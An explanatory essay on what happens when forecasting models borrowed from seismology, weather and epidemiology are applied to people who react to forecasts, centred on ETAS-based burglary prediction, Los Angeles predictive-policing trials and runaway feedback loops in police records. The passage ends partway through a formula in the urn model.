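# Applying models of earthquakes, epidemics and weather to people who react to forecasts

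## What earthquake, weather and epidemic forecasts take for granted

A statistical forecast uses past records to estimate the probability of a future event or a range of likely values for a future quantity. The forecaster picks a mathematical model, fits it to the records by adjusting its parameters until the model matches them as closely as it can, and runs it forward. Seismologists forecast aftershocks this way from earlier aftershock sequences. Epidemiologists fit models of contagion to case counts, and weather services use statistics on past errors to correct their physical simulations of the atmosphere.

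Researchers have since applied several of these models to human affairs. One family, the self-exciting processes, describes events that each raise the rate of further events for a while. Reinhart (2017), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, traced the family through seismology, epidemiology and criminology, where separate literatures had developed it with little contact. The standard earthquake model in the family, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, takes its name from epidemics. Researchers have also applied other models of natural processes to social networks, markets and elections. Unlike faults and storms, burglars, traders and voters can learn of a forecast and act on it, or be affected when somebody else does. A person, group or institution whose behaviour can change in this way is a reactive target.

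### The unaffected target

Fitting a model to past data makes sense only if the process that produced the data will continue. Forecasters know that the process can change, as when the climate warms or a virus mutates, and they refit their models when it does. They usually don't state the narrower assumption that forecasts themselves don't change the process. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of predictions that influence their own targets, points out that this assumption is built into the usual mathematical formulation of machine learning, in which data come from a fixed source that no model's predictions can alter.

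Aftershocks meet the assumption that a forecast does not change the event it predicts. The US Geological Survey (USGS) posts forecasts after earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the contiguous United States, giving the likely number of aftershocks and the chance of a damaging one over the next day, week, month and year. Larger mainshocks set off more aftershocks. The rate then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so the first day brings about ten times as many as the tenth, but their magnitudes do not shrink. The first forecast uses parameters from earlier sequences in similar regions, and seismologists later blend in data from the current one. The model has no term for what people do after reading the forecast, and none is necessary. If officials close a cracked bridge, the next tremor will injure fewer people, but its timing and strength will be the same.

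Weather works the same way, and economists have measured how much people's responses matter. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) studied every hurricane that made landfall in the United States between 2005 and 2022. Forecasts drove spending on protection before the storm, and total damage rose significantly where the forecast had been too low. Improvements in forecasting since 2007 cut total costs by 19%, an average of $2 billion per hurricane. In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) studied ordinary heat and cold, using twelve years of American deaths and forecasts. Forecasts that were too mild raised mortality, but forecasts that were too extreme did not lower it. Because the two kinds of error do not cancel out, greater accuracy saves lives. They estimate that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year.

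Neither result shows a forecast changing the weather. Forecasts don't affect wind speed or temperature, but they can affect damage and deaths because people react to them. Whether a forecast can change its target therefore depends on the quantity being forecast, not the scientific field. If a weather service published the expected number of deaths in Thursday's heatwave instead of the expected temperature, its forecast could change the number of deaths, unlike the forecasts on which meteorology built its reputation.

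### Frequent checks

Weather and aftershock forecasters also have the advantage of finding out quickly and often how wrong they were. After a large American earthquake, the USGS issues its first forecast within 20 minutes and updates it 74 more times over the following year. A one-day forecast can be compared with the record the next day. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) could therefore test its model on 80 aftershock sequences from 2024 and 2025 alone. Hurricane forecasters have used such comparisons to improve. *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the typical error fell from 13 to 20 mph before a national improvement programme began to between 9 and 13 mph from 2013 onwards.

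Probability forecasts need this abundance more than other forecasts do. One dry day after a forecast of a 30% chance of rain doesn't show whether the forecast was good. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, a property forecasters call calibration. Scores for probability forecasts, such as the Brier score, also need many outcomes to separate skill from luck. Somebody who forecasts rain every day has 365 results after a year, while a forecaster of US presidential elections would need 1,460 years to collect as many.

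A forecast can fail even when it doesn't affect its target, as earthquakes show. The same 2026 work cites two examples. The seismic-gap hypothesis, which holds that a long-quiet stretch of fault is due to rupture, failed in tests on later earthquakes. At Parkfield, California, seismologists installed a dense network of instruments to catch an earthquake that arrived a decade late and without any precursor they could detect. Aftershocks are tractable because each sequence produces plenty of data early on, and these constrain forecasts of what follows. A model that works for aftershocks loses part of what made it work if its target reacts to forecasts or if there is no steady supply of data to check it against.

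### Public and private forecasts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity and so disturb the outcome it described. He thought this separated social forecasting from the forecasting of natural events. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which reach nobody who could affect the outcome, from public forecasts, which do reach such people and may change what happens. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner base their own account on this distinction.

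The response function, y = R(f), gives the outcome y that follows when forecast f is announced. Suppose that 80 of every 100 drivers in a town take the main road on an ordinary morning. A traffic analyst who predicts 80 and tells nobody has made a correct private forecast. Now suppose the analyst broadcasts the forecast, and drivers respond according to R(f) = 90 − f/2, because more of them take another route when the forecast is higher. Broadcasting 80 leaves only 50 drivers on the main road. If the analyst broadcasts 50 the next day, 65 turn up. Broadcasting 60 brings exactly 60, so 60 is a correct public forecast. It differs from the correct private forecast of 80, and the analyst could not have found it in records from before the broadcasts began.

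The analyst's first broadcast was a self-defeating forecast, one that makes its own outcome less likely. A self-fulfilling forecast makes its outcome more likely. For example, a video site predicts that a visitor will enjoy a clip and so places it at the top of the page, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If the outcome is plotted against the forecast, the line slopes down for a self-defeating forecast and up for a self-fulfilling one. The line is flat for aftershocks, because forecasts don't affect them, and standard fitting assumes that it is always flat.

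Epidemics fall between these cases. A forecast does not affect the virus, but it can change the behavior of the people who spread it. The transmission rate that an epidemiologist fits to case counts is roughly the number of contacts people have multiplied by the chance that a contact passes on the infection. That chance depends largely on biology and will be much the same next month whatever anyone publishes, but the number of contacts can fall within days if a forecast is frightening enough. Epidemic forecasts can therefore rely on past records less in a new pandemic than in a routine influenza winter, because people are more alarmed.

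### Earthquakes that people can turn down

Conversely, a physical system can become reactive when people control what drives it. Oil wells in Oklahoma bring up large amounts of salt water, and operators dispose of it by pumping it into deep rock. The added pressure reduces friction on old faults and lets them slip. According to *Shale-Gas-Related Induced Seismicity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the state had one or two earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more a year before 2009 and more than 900 in 2015.

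Traditional hazard maps assume that earthquake rates stay constant over long periods. Langenbruch, Weingarten and Zoback (2018), in *Physics-based forecasting of man-made earthquake hazards in Oklahoma and Kansas*, objected that this cannot hold when companies decide how much to inject, and they tied the expected rate to the pumping:

R = (dP/dt)² × 10^(Σ − bM)

Here R is the monthly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more at a given place, dP/dt is how fast pressure is rising in the rock below, Σ measures how many faults are close to slipping, and b sets how quickly the number of earthquakes falls as magnitude increases. Because dP/dt is squared, pressure that rises half as fast causes a quarter as many earthquakes. They forecast about 190, 130 and 100 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more for 2018, 2019 and 2020 if injection stayed at its March 2018 level.

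Forecasts of earthquakes caused by wastewater disposal depend heavily on how much operators inject. PreventionWeb's *USA: Forecasting seismicity from wastewater disposal in Oklahoma*, which summarises a separate modelling study, gives the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more in Oklahoma before 2025 as 14–46% at 2018 injection rates, and as 81–90% if operators injected as much as the state allowed. In *Mitigation and optimization of induced seismicity using physics-based forecasting*, Hill, Weingarten and colleagues (2024) computed the best choice of wells and monthly rates for three five-year plans in the Raton Basin, on the border of Colorado and New Mexico: a 70% cut in injection, the same total volume at the lowest possible hazard, and the largest volume that would leave the hazard unchanged. Operators can use this sort of forecast to choose the outcome, but nobody can check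 most of it afterwards, because the plans they reject never happen.

There is little evidence that forecasts changed what operators did in Oklahoma. Injection fell by about half from its peak and the earthquake rate by about 80%, but Langenbruch and colleagues attribute the fall in injection to market forces and state orders. In 2016 the state ordered a 40% cut in injection in the most susceptible areas. Seismologists forecast the effect of that order after it was issued, so their forecast did not prompt it. *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* confirms that earthquakes did decrease.

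*Real-Time Imaging, Forecasting, and Management of Human-Induced Seismicity at Preston New Road* (Clarke, Verdon and colleagues, 2019) describes a clearer case, at a shale gas well in Lancashire. British rules forced the operator, Cuadrilla, to stop pumping whenever an earthquake reached magnitude 0.5, and repeated stops led it to pause work in November 2018. Clarke's team had been comparing the energy of the earthquakes with the volume of fluid injected to update its estimate of the largest earthquake to expect, and it told the regulator that it expected nothing above magnitude 2. Partly because of that forecast, Cuadrilla resumed in December, in a section of the well that it hoped would miss the fault responsible. Some of the new stages hit the fault anyway, so the forecast had contributed to two more earthquakes above the threshold, though the largest reached only 1.5.

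An alarming forecast can help prevent the earthquake it predicts, and many engineers would like it to. Fixed thresholds like Lancashire's trigger a response only after the ground has moved. *Validating induced seismicity forecast models* (2016) reports that in practice operators have acted too late to avoid large events, and proposes using continuous forecasts in injection decisions. If such a system forecasts a damaging earthquake and the operator stops pumping in time, the forecast will look like an error in the records even though it helped prevent the earthquake.

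### Three questions for a borrowed model

When a model moves from a natural target to a reactive one, three things can go wrong.

A borrowed model can fail first because its mechanism doesn't fit the new target, even when nobody reacts to the forecasts, as Preston New Road also shows. Mancini, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Hydraulic Fracturing Induced Seismicity*, applied ETAS to about 93,000 tiny earthquakes from two wells at the site. ETAS treats earthquakes as a steady background plus the aftershocks of earlier earthquakes. During the busiest periods it underestimated the hourly count by a factor of ten, because it did not account for the pumping that was driving the earthquakes. Making the background rate proportional to the injection rate improved the forecasts. With parameters from the first well, the revised model forecast the second well better than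 a standard ETAS model fitted to the second well's own data.

Using a forecast can also change which events get recorded. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of police software that registers crime only in the neighbourhoods where it has sent patrols. Similarly, a lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan.

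The third question is whether the forecast changes the outcome. In another of their examples, a lender predicts that a customer may default and charges a higher interest rate to compensate, which makes default more likely. Researchers have studied this less than changes to the training data. Of the 24 papers Pagan and colleagues reviewed, they listed five under loops that alter the training data and one under loops that alter the outcome. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a later version of the same classification, covers 27 papers and lists three on outcomes. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, also complain that researchers on algorithmic fairness have studied bias at length but have hardly studied how predictions steer outcomes.

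These effects can hide one another, so they need separate answers. A district might have 100 offences a month, of which the police record 40. A forecast sends extra patrols there, which deter 20 offences. With more officers present, the police now record half of the remaining 80, again 40. Recorded crime stays the same, although the forecast has changed both the amount of crime and the share that police record. With slightly different numbers, recorded crime would rise while real crime fell, and the software would appear to have been right about the district.

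The remedies differ as well. If the mechanism does not fit, researchers need another model. If the records are distorted, they need data that do not depend on where the forecast pointed, such as a survey of victims. To find out whether the forecast has changed the outcome itself, they need to compare places or periods with and without the forecast. Many start with a silent test, in which they make and score forecasts but withhold them from anyone who would act on them. This cleanly measures the accuracy of a forecast that stays private, but on its own it cannot give the response function, which describes what happens once people start to use the forecast.

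## The earthquake aftershock model fitted to burglaries in Los Angeles

Burglaries cluster much as earthquakes do. In *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2011) counted the days between pairs of burglaries less than 200 metres apart in Los Angeles's San Fernando Valley. They found a surplus of pairs only a few days apart, similar to the surplus among pairs of nearby earthquakes in Southern California. They therefore adapted the seismologists' ETAS model and fitted it to the burglaries. Whether the model suits burglary depends on what its terms represent.

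### Background, triggering and the branching ratio

A self-exciting process has background events, which arrive on their own, as well as triggered ones, and both kinds can trigger more. For events in time alone, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over every earlier event i, which happened at time tᵢ. The triggering kernel g gives the extra rate that an event still contributes after a certain delay. A simple choice is g(t) = nβe^(−βt), which starts at nβ and fades at a rate of β per day. Its integral over all future time is the branching ratio n, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

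Suppose a neighbourhood has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, a branching ratio of 0.2 and a decay rate of 0.1 a day. Just after a burglary the extra rate is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the total rate doubles to 0.04 a day. The extra rate halves in about a week and falls to a twentieth of its starting value in a month. On average the burglary triggers 0.2 others, which trigger 0.04 between them, which trigger 0.008, and so on. Each background burglary therefore leads to an average of 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25 burglaries, including itself. The neighbourhood has about nine burglaries a year, of which about seven are background events and two are triggered. The triggered share, 20%, equals the branching ratio, as it does in any self-exciting process in a steady state.

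In his review, Reinhart gives the expected size of a cluster as 1/(1 − n), where n is the branching ratio. Clusters average two events when n is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. When n is below 1, each generation is smaller on average than the one before and the cascade dies out. At exactly 1 the expected size is infinite, and above 1 a cascade can go on for ever. Some estimates of n for financial markets are close to 1.

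The ETAS model adds place and magnitude. Zhuang, Werner and colleagues (2011), in *Basic models of seismicity*, a guide for seismologists, write the rate at time t and place (x, y) as

λ(t, x, y) = μ(x, y) + Σ κ(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ) f(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ; mᵢ)

The background μ(x, y) varies from place to place but not over time. The productivity κ(m) is the expected number of direct aftershocks of an earthquake of magnitude m, and grows exponentially with m. The functions g and f describe how those aftershocks are spread over time and over the surrounding area, and each adds up to 1. For g, seismologists use a power law, which fades much more slowly than the exponential curve in the burglary example. Zhuang's team fitted the model to earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in central and western Japan between 1926 and 1995. With their parameters, one extra unit of magnitude triples the expected number of direct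 aftershocks. About 39% of direct aftershocks come within a day, and 31% come more than 100 days later.

None of these terms describes rock, because seismologists built ETAS from statistical regularities in earthquake catalogues. Zhuang and colleagues cite comparisons in which it described short-term clustering better than a model derived from the physics of faults. Because ETAS is so general, it was easy to apply in other fields, but a good fit is also weak evidence of why events cluster. For earthquakes, some of the evidence that one rupture sets off another comes from outside the model, since a slipping fault measurably changes the stress on the rock around it.

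### Estimating which event triggered which

An earthquake catalogue lists times, places and magnitudes but not which events were aftershocks, and police records don't show which burglaries followed from others. Researchers have to estimate this from the model, in which the rate at any moment is the sum of a background rate and contributions from earlier events. The probability that an event was a background event is the background rate divided by the total rate when it occurred. The probability that a particular earlier event triggered it is the earlier event's contribution divided by the same total.

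If a burglary occurs in the neighbourhood above 7 days after one earlier burglary and 20 days after another, the background contributes 0.02 to the rate, the more recent burglary about 0.0099 and the older one about 0.0027. The new burglary therefore has a 61% chance of being a background event, a 30% chance of having followed from the more recent burglary and an 8% chance of having followed from the older one.

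This calculation uses the background rate and the kernel, which are what the researchers want to find, so they iterate. They start by guessing the probabilities, then estimate the background rate from the events that are probably background and the kernel from the pairs in which one event probably triggered the other. They recalculate the probabilities from these estimates and repeat until the numbers barely change.

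Seismologists needed decades to agree on the shape of their kernel. Mohler's team had no such history for burglary, so they estimated the shape from the data. They checked the procedure on five simulated data sets with a true branching ratio of 0.2 and a true average delay of 10 days, and it estimated branching ratios between 0.197 and 0.210 and delays between 11 and 13 days. Because the simulations followed the model's own assumptions, they show that the method can find triggering of the assumed kind, but they don't test whether it would report triggering where there is none.

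### Burglaries in the San Fernando Valley

The researchers fitted the model to 5,376 residential burglaries that the Los Angeles Police Department recorded in 2004 and 2005 in an area 18 kilometres by 18 kilometres. Victims often knew only that the break-in had happened while they were at work, so the researchers used the midpoint of the possible period as its time. They dropped magnitude because a burglary has no obvious equivalent, so in the model every burglary triggers the same number of others on average. They also let the background rate vary over time across the whole area, to allow for seasons and the higher rate on weekdays, when people are out.

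The fitted model classed 706 burglaries, or 13.1%, as triggered by earlier ones. About 63% of those were at the same house as the triggering burglary, and most of the rest were within 50 to 100 metres, more often along a street than in other directions. The extra risk peaked sharply one to two days after a burglary, which Mohler and colleagues attributed to sprees in which one burglar visits several neighbouring houses. It had a smaller peak at about a week, perhaps because burglars or residents keep weekly routines. After 7 to 10 days the extra risk dropped to an intermediate level and stayed there for several hundred days.

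That plateau is the weakest point of the comparison with aftershocks. In two years of data, a risk that stays raised for most of a year is hard to tell from one that was always high. The background map could not have picked up a single vulnerable house, because the researchers smoothed it over a distance that took in at least the 15 nearest background burglaries. If one house on a quiet street had a bad lock and three break-ins, the model could only treat the second and third as consequences of the first.

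The researchers then tested how well the model would have forecast burglaries in 2005. They divided the area into cells 200 metres square, ranked the cells each day using only the data up to that day, and counted how many of the next day's burglaries fell in the highest-ranked ones. With 10% of the area flagged, the model's cells contained 660 of the year's 2,627 burglaries, or 25%. The cells flagged by a "prospective" hotspot map, an existing method that scores each place by its recent burglaries and gives more weight to closer and more recent ones, contained 547, or 21%. Cells flagged at random would have contained about 263. The model's flagged cells, which covered 32 square kilometres, contained roughly one more burglary every three days than the map's.

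Little of that advantage can be credited to the aftershock idea. The hotspot map used only burglaries from the previous two months, and the researchers attributed its lower score to its neglect of the background rate. When they searched for the map settings that would have worked best in 2005, they found that the map should use 39 weeks of burglaries, which makes it much more like a plain long-run average. Their own model, with its background tuned in the same way, still did better at every percentage of cells flagged. They did not test it against a version that kept the background but removed the triggering, which would have isolated what triggering added.

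Liu, Miscouridou and Sulem (2026), in *Flexible and Scalable Bayesian Modelling of Spatio-Temporal Hawkes Processes*, did make that comparison. They fitted several models to 3,013 break-ins in Vancouver in 2013 and scored them on the 3,033 in 2014. Models in which burglaries could trigger others fitted the 2014 data clearly better than a model with only a background rate that varied over space and time. Even a model with triggering and a constant background beat it. Recent burglaries therefore help predict the next ones in a way that a smooth background rate doesn't, but this doesn't settle whether they cause later burglaries or only reflect the same underlying conditions.

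### Returning burglars and vulnerable places

Criminologists have debated the same question, calling the two explanations "boost" and "flag". Under the boost explanation, a burglary raises the risk to a house, for example because the burglar now knows the layout and returns to steal the replacement television. Under the flag explanation, a burglary is only a sign that the house was already attractive, and different burglars find it independently.

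Flagging alone, in which a burglary only reveals that a house was already vulnerable, can explain why burgled houses are more likely than others to be burgled again. If 900 of 1,000 houses have a 1% chance of a burglary each year and the other 100 have a 20% chance, the average chance is 2.9%. About two thirds of the houses burgled this year will be among the vulnerable 100, so the average chance for burgled houses next year is 14%. That is almost five times the average for all houses, even though no burglary changed any house's risk.

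Timing offers a way to separate the two accounts, because the raised risk after a burglary should fade if the burglary itself boosted it, but not if the house was equally vulnerable all along. Johnson (2008), in *Repeat Burglary Victimisation*, simulated streets of houses with and without a boost. Differences between houses were enough to concentrate burglaries in certain places, but he could reproduce the timing of repeat burglaries only by adding a process like contagion.

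Arrest records support the same conclusion. *Them Again?* (Bernasco, 2008) compared every pair among 3,624 solved burglaries in and around The Hague from 1996 to 2004. The same offender was involved in 98% of pairs at the same address within a week, compared with 89% for different addresses up to 100 metres apart and 2% for addresses more than a kilometre apart. The share fell with time, to 31% for pairs at the same address more than three months apart, which is consistent with some houses attracting one burglar after another.

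These figures come from the 6% of recorded burglaries that the police solved, and Bernasco warns that solved cases are probably a biased sample. Police who arrest somebody for one burglary tend to look into similar ones nearby, so pairs of burglaries by the same offender are more likely to be solved together. The true shares may be much lower, although this bias would have to be very strong to explain the whole drop from 89% to 2%.

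Even when the same burglar returns, the first burglary may not have caused the later ones. If somebody sets out to break into three houses in one evening, all three break-ins result from that decision, and the first does not cause the other two. Many near repeats belong to a series like this, committed in a single night or day. The formula can't distinguish a burglary that causes another from two burglaries with a shared cause. That may not matter for forecasting tomorrow's burglaries, but it matters a great deal for preventing them, because an arrest would end the series, while a better lock on the first house might only send the burglar next door.

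### How far the two explanations can be separated

Reinhart and Greenhouse (2018), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, accept that simulations like Johnson's can distinguish a world where one burglary boosts the risk of others nearby from a world where it doesn't, but they object that this doesn't give the size of the boost. Burglaries cluster both because some places have a lasting higher risk and because one burglary triggers others, so a model that leaves out part of one cause will overestimate the other.

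They measured the error by simulating crimes on a grid where two features of each place affected the crime rate. When they fitted the model with one feature missing, the estimated branching ratio was too high by 0.18 on average, and triggering seemed to last 70% longer than it did. Conversely, an analyst who studies risky places but ignores triggering can conclude that a harmless district is dangerous when crimes spill into it from next door. An earlier theoretical result holds that the estimates still approach the truth as data accumulate if the missing features have small enough effects, but nobody can check that condition for unmeasured features.

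The pattern in the simulations also appeared in real data. Reinhart and Greenhouse studied 2,892 burglaries in Pittsburgh between June 2011 and June 2012. When their model described each city block only by its population density, they estimated that each burglary triggered 0.76 others. The estimate fell to 0.59 when they added whether anybody lived on the block, how many residents owned their homes and some demographic figures. When they also let recent thefts and car thefts trigger burglaries, the estimate for burglaries themselves fell to 0.45. The 95% confidence interval around the first estimate was 0.72 to 0.81, which excluded both later estimates. Such intervals allow for chance but assume that the model is right. Reinhart and Greenhouse took the remaining errors as a sign that the model still lacked important differences between places, and that even the lower figures might be too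 high.

The same inflation occurs outside burglary. *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026), a study of newly diagnosed patients, found that ignoring differences in patients' underlying risk made seizures appear to trigger one another more strongly and for longer. Changes in the background rate over time have a similar effect. *Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes* (2026) calculates an apparent branching ratio of 0.94 for a process that has no triggering but whose background rate drifts up and down over about ten minutes.

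Mohler (2013), in *Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data*, tried to allow for such drift. He fitted a model in which the background rate fluctuated at random and events could also trigger one another, using weekly counts of burglaries and car thefts in a single Chicago police beat from 2001 to 2012. The model attributed 55% of the crimes to triggering, with a standard deviation of 7 points. When he ran the same method on simulated data without any triggering, the estimated triggered share was near zero most of the time but reached a sixth of events in busy periods. The Chicago estimate is well above a sixth, but the Los Angeles estimate of 13% is slightly below it. This comparison is only a rough warning, because the Los Angeles estimate comes from a different method and from data with locations.

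| Data | What the background allowed for | Branching ratio or triggered share |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles burglaries, 2004–05 (Mohler and colleagues) | Smoothed map, changes over time across the whole area | 0.13 |
| Vancouver break-ins, 2013 (Liu and colleagues) | Flexible variation over space and time | 0.21 |
| Burglary and car theft in one Chicago beat, 2001–12 (Mohler) | Random fluctuation over time, no locations | 0.55 |
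| Pittsburgh burglaries, 2011–12 (Reinhart and Greenhouse) | Population density | 0.76 |
| The same Pittsburgh burglaries | Population density, housing and demographic figures | 0.59 |

Some of this spread may be real, because the cities and types of crime differ, but much of it comes from modelling choices. The Vancouver model counted triggering only within about three weeks and a few hundred metres, which rules out anything like the long plateau in Los Angeles. The Pittsburgh model excluded repeats at exactly the same location, the most common kind in Los Angeles, and still produced a ratio several times as high. The model's background rate also could not vary with the seasons.

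Liu and colleagues conclude that their results confirm that crime spreads like an epidemic, and they recommend rapid policing around each new incident. In their own checks, the model's timing passed most tests, but break-ins were more clustered in space than the model could account for, probably because it left out some features of places. This is a reason for caution, because simulations by Reinhart and Greenhouse show that such omissions usually raise the estimate of triggering.

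If each burglary triggers 0.13 others on average, preventing one background burglary prevents 1.15 in all. If each triggers 0.76, preventing one prevents more than four, which could justify a far larger police effort. If the clusters instead come from lasting differences between places, preventing one burglary prevents only that one, and money for patrols might do more good if spent on locks or lighting.

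### Forecasts that nobody received

The Los Angeles test used past records and was run at least several years after the burglaries. The forecasts led no officer to patrol the flagged cells in 2005 and no burglar to avoid them, so the 660 burglaries measure only how well the model forecasts when nobody reacts. The test was fair for that purpose because each day's ranking used only earlier data. The Vancouver comparison, which scored models from one year on the next year's records, has the same limit.

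If patrol cars had gone to the flagged cells, as they did in later police trials, they might have prevented some of the 660 burglaries and moved others a few streets away, into cells that the model ranked as safe. If a cluster then faded in the records, the police might have been the cause as easily as the decay modeled by the kernel.

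## Police patrols guided by the burglary forecasts

Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department went on patrol with maps of the places where crime was most likely that day. The aftershock model chose the places on some days, and a police analyst chose them on others. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports the results, along with those of a trial in Kent, England, where the police never received the forecasts. Two of the seven authors were co-founders of PredPol, a company that sold such forecasts to police departments, and three more sat on its board of advisors.

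### The model against the analysts

The researchers divided each area into boxes 150 metres square, about the size of a city block. They used a simplified ETAS model in which every box has its own background crime rate, estimated from the past 365 days, and each crime temporarily raises the rate only in its own box. In Los Angeles the target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

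For each 12-hour shift, the software picked the twenty boxes with the highest rates, and an analyst independently picked twenty as well. In Foothill, one of the three divisions, the maps covered 24 hours. A random draw decided which map the officers would carry the next day. The maps looked the same, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers were told to use their spare time to "get in the box" and to choose their own tactics there. Earlier trials had randomly assigned fixed places to receive extra patrols, but these boxes could move every shift, so the researchers randomised 510 days instead.

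Because patrols could prevent some of the predicted crimes, the researchers also scored forecasts that officers were not using. In Kent they scored both sets of boxes on 58 days without showing either to officers. In Southwest, a Los Angeles division, they scored the model on the 117 days when officers carried the analyst's map, and the analyst on the 117 days when officers carried the model's.

| Silent test | Crimes inside the model's boxes | Inside the analyst's boxes | Inside boxes placed at random |
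|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts, but the analysts were not a demanding standard. The one in Kent spent three to four hours a day on the task and did no better, statistically, than a map of the places with the most crimes in the past week. In Southwest, the same kind of map predicted 2.9% of crimes, slightly more than the analyst.

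The result also gives little support to the idea that crimes have aftershocks. In Southwest, 97% of the model's boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. The software mostly flagged blocks with a long record of crime, while the analyst followed the latest incidents. The researchers compared the model with maps of the past three and seven days but not with a simple count over the past year, so once again they did not measure what the triggering term added.

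### Withheld and patrolled boxes

Southwest is the only place where the same model had both a silent test and a test with patrols. The model's boxes contained 46 of 986 crimes (4.7%) when officers did not have them and 38 of 981 (3.9%) when they did. Mohler and colleagues took the fall as a sign that patrols were preventing crime. It may have been, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about two times in five. Reliably detecting a real drop of that size would have required roughly ten times as many crimes. Between the same two tests, the share of crimes in the analyst's boxes went from 2.1% to 2.2%.

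The better-known result is that patrols using the model's maps cut crime by 7.4%. This figure does not come from comparing the days with the model's map to the days with the analyst's, which had almost the same amount of crime: 981 offences against 986 in Southwest. It comes from a regression across all three divisions:

crimes in a division on one day = μ + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

Here μ is the division's expected crime with no patrols in the boxes. On days with the model's map, β was −0.00098, or about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. At the average patrol time of 31 minutes per box per day, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, out of about 58.

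The researchers randomised the maps but not how long officers spent in the boxes. Officers visited boxes when they had spare time, and they had less of it when many calls came in. High crime on a given day may therefore have reduced patrolling, which would give a negative β even if patrols prevented no crime.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the silent test. If patrols had prevented 7.4% of crime in Southwest, they would have prevented about 70 offences over the 117 days. The boxes had 46 offences when officers stayed away, and the drop inside them was eight. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from outside the boxes, for instance because a burglar who sees a patrol car stays at home for the rest of the day. Mohler and colleagues suggest such an effect, and other trials of hotspot patrols have found benefits in nearby streets, but this trial did not measure effects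 outside the boxes separately.

On days with the analyst's map, the estimated drop was 3.5%, but the true drop could have been zero. This doesn't show that the model's maps prevented more crime, because both estimates are so imprecise that the gap between them could easily be chance. Two of the same researchers conceded this in a later article, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluated programmes, nevertheless rates the scheme "Promising" and describes the 7.4% drop as a significant reduction compared with patrols based on analysts' maps.

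### A model without police in it

Mohler and colleagues write that a chain of crimes either dies out on its own or ends because the police interrupt it, and that their model does not account for police interruption. The omission matters little in a test where officers don't see the forecasts, but it matters a great deal once they use them, because the software re-estimates its parameters every day from records that the patrols have affected.

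Suppose a block would have 12 burglaries a year without patrols, and patrols prevent four, so only eight are recorded. A block across the division with nine burglaries and no patrols now ranks higher, so the officers move there, and the first block goes back to 12. The forecast for the first block was self-defeating, and the software cannot distinguish a block that has become safe from one that officers are keeping safe. Mohler and colleagues propose adding the times and places of patrols to the model, which would at least make the distinction possible.

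### Drug crime in Oakland

Patrols can also affect the records without affecting crime. Burglary victims usually have a reason to call the police, but drug users don't report themselves, so recorded drug crime depends heavily on where officers look. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested what happens when software learns from such records. They estimated where drug users lived in Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

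They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent officers to the neighbourhoods that already dominated the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. So far, a biased sample has only produced a biased forecast, which would happen even if no officer acted on the forecast.

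Lum and Isaac simulated the feedback by assuming that sending officers to a flagged place would increase the crime recorded there by 20%, and by adding the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rates of flagged and unflagged places widened over the year. Because the 20% was assumed rather than measured, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real department.

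### Two areas and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the feedback loop to a model simple enough to solve exactly. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each area. Every day somebody draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The balls are both the record of past crime and the rule for where to send the officer next.

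Suppose that 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B turn up a crime. Patrols in proportion to crime would spend 11/21 of their time in B, or 52.4%. If b is B's current share of the balls, B's expected share of new balls is

0.11b / (0.11b + 0.10(1 − b))

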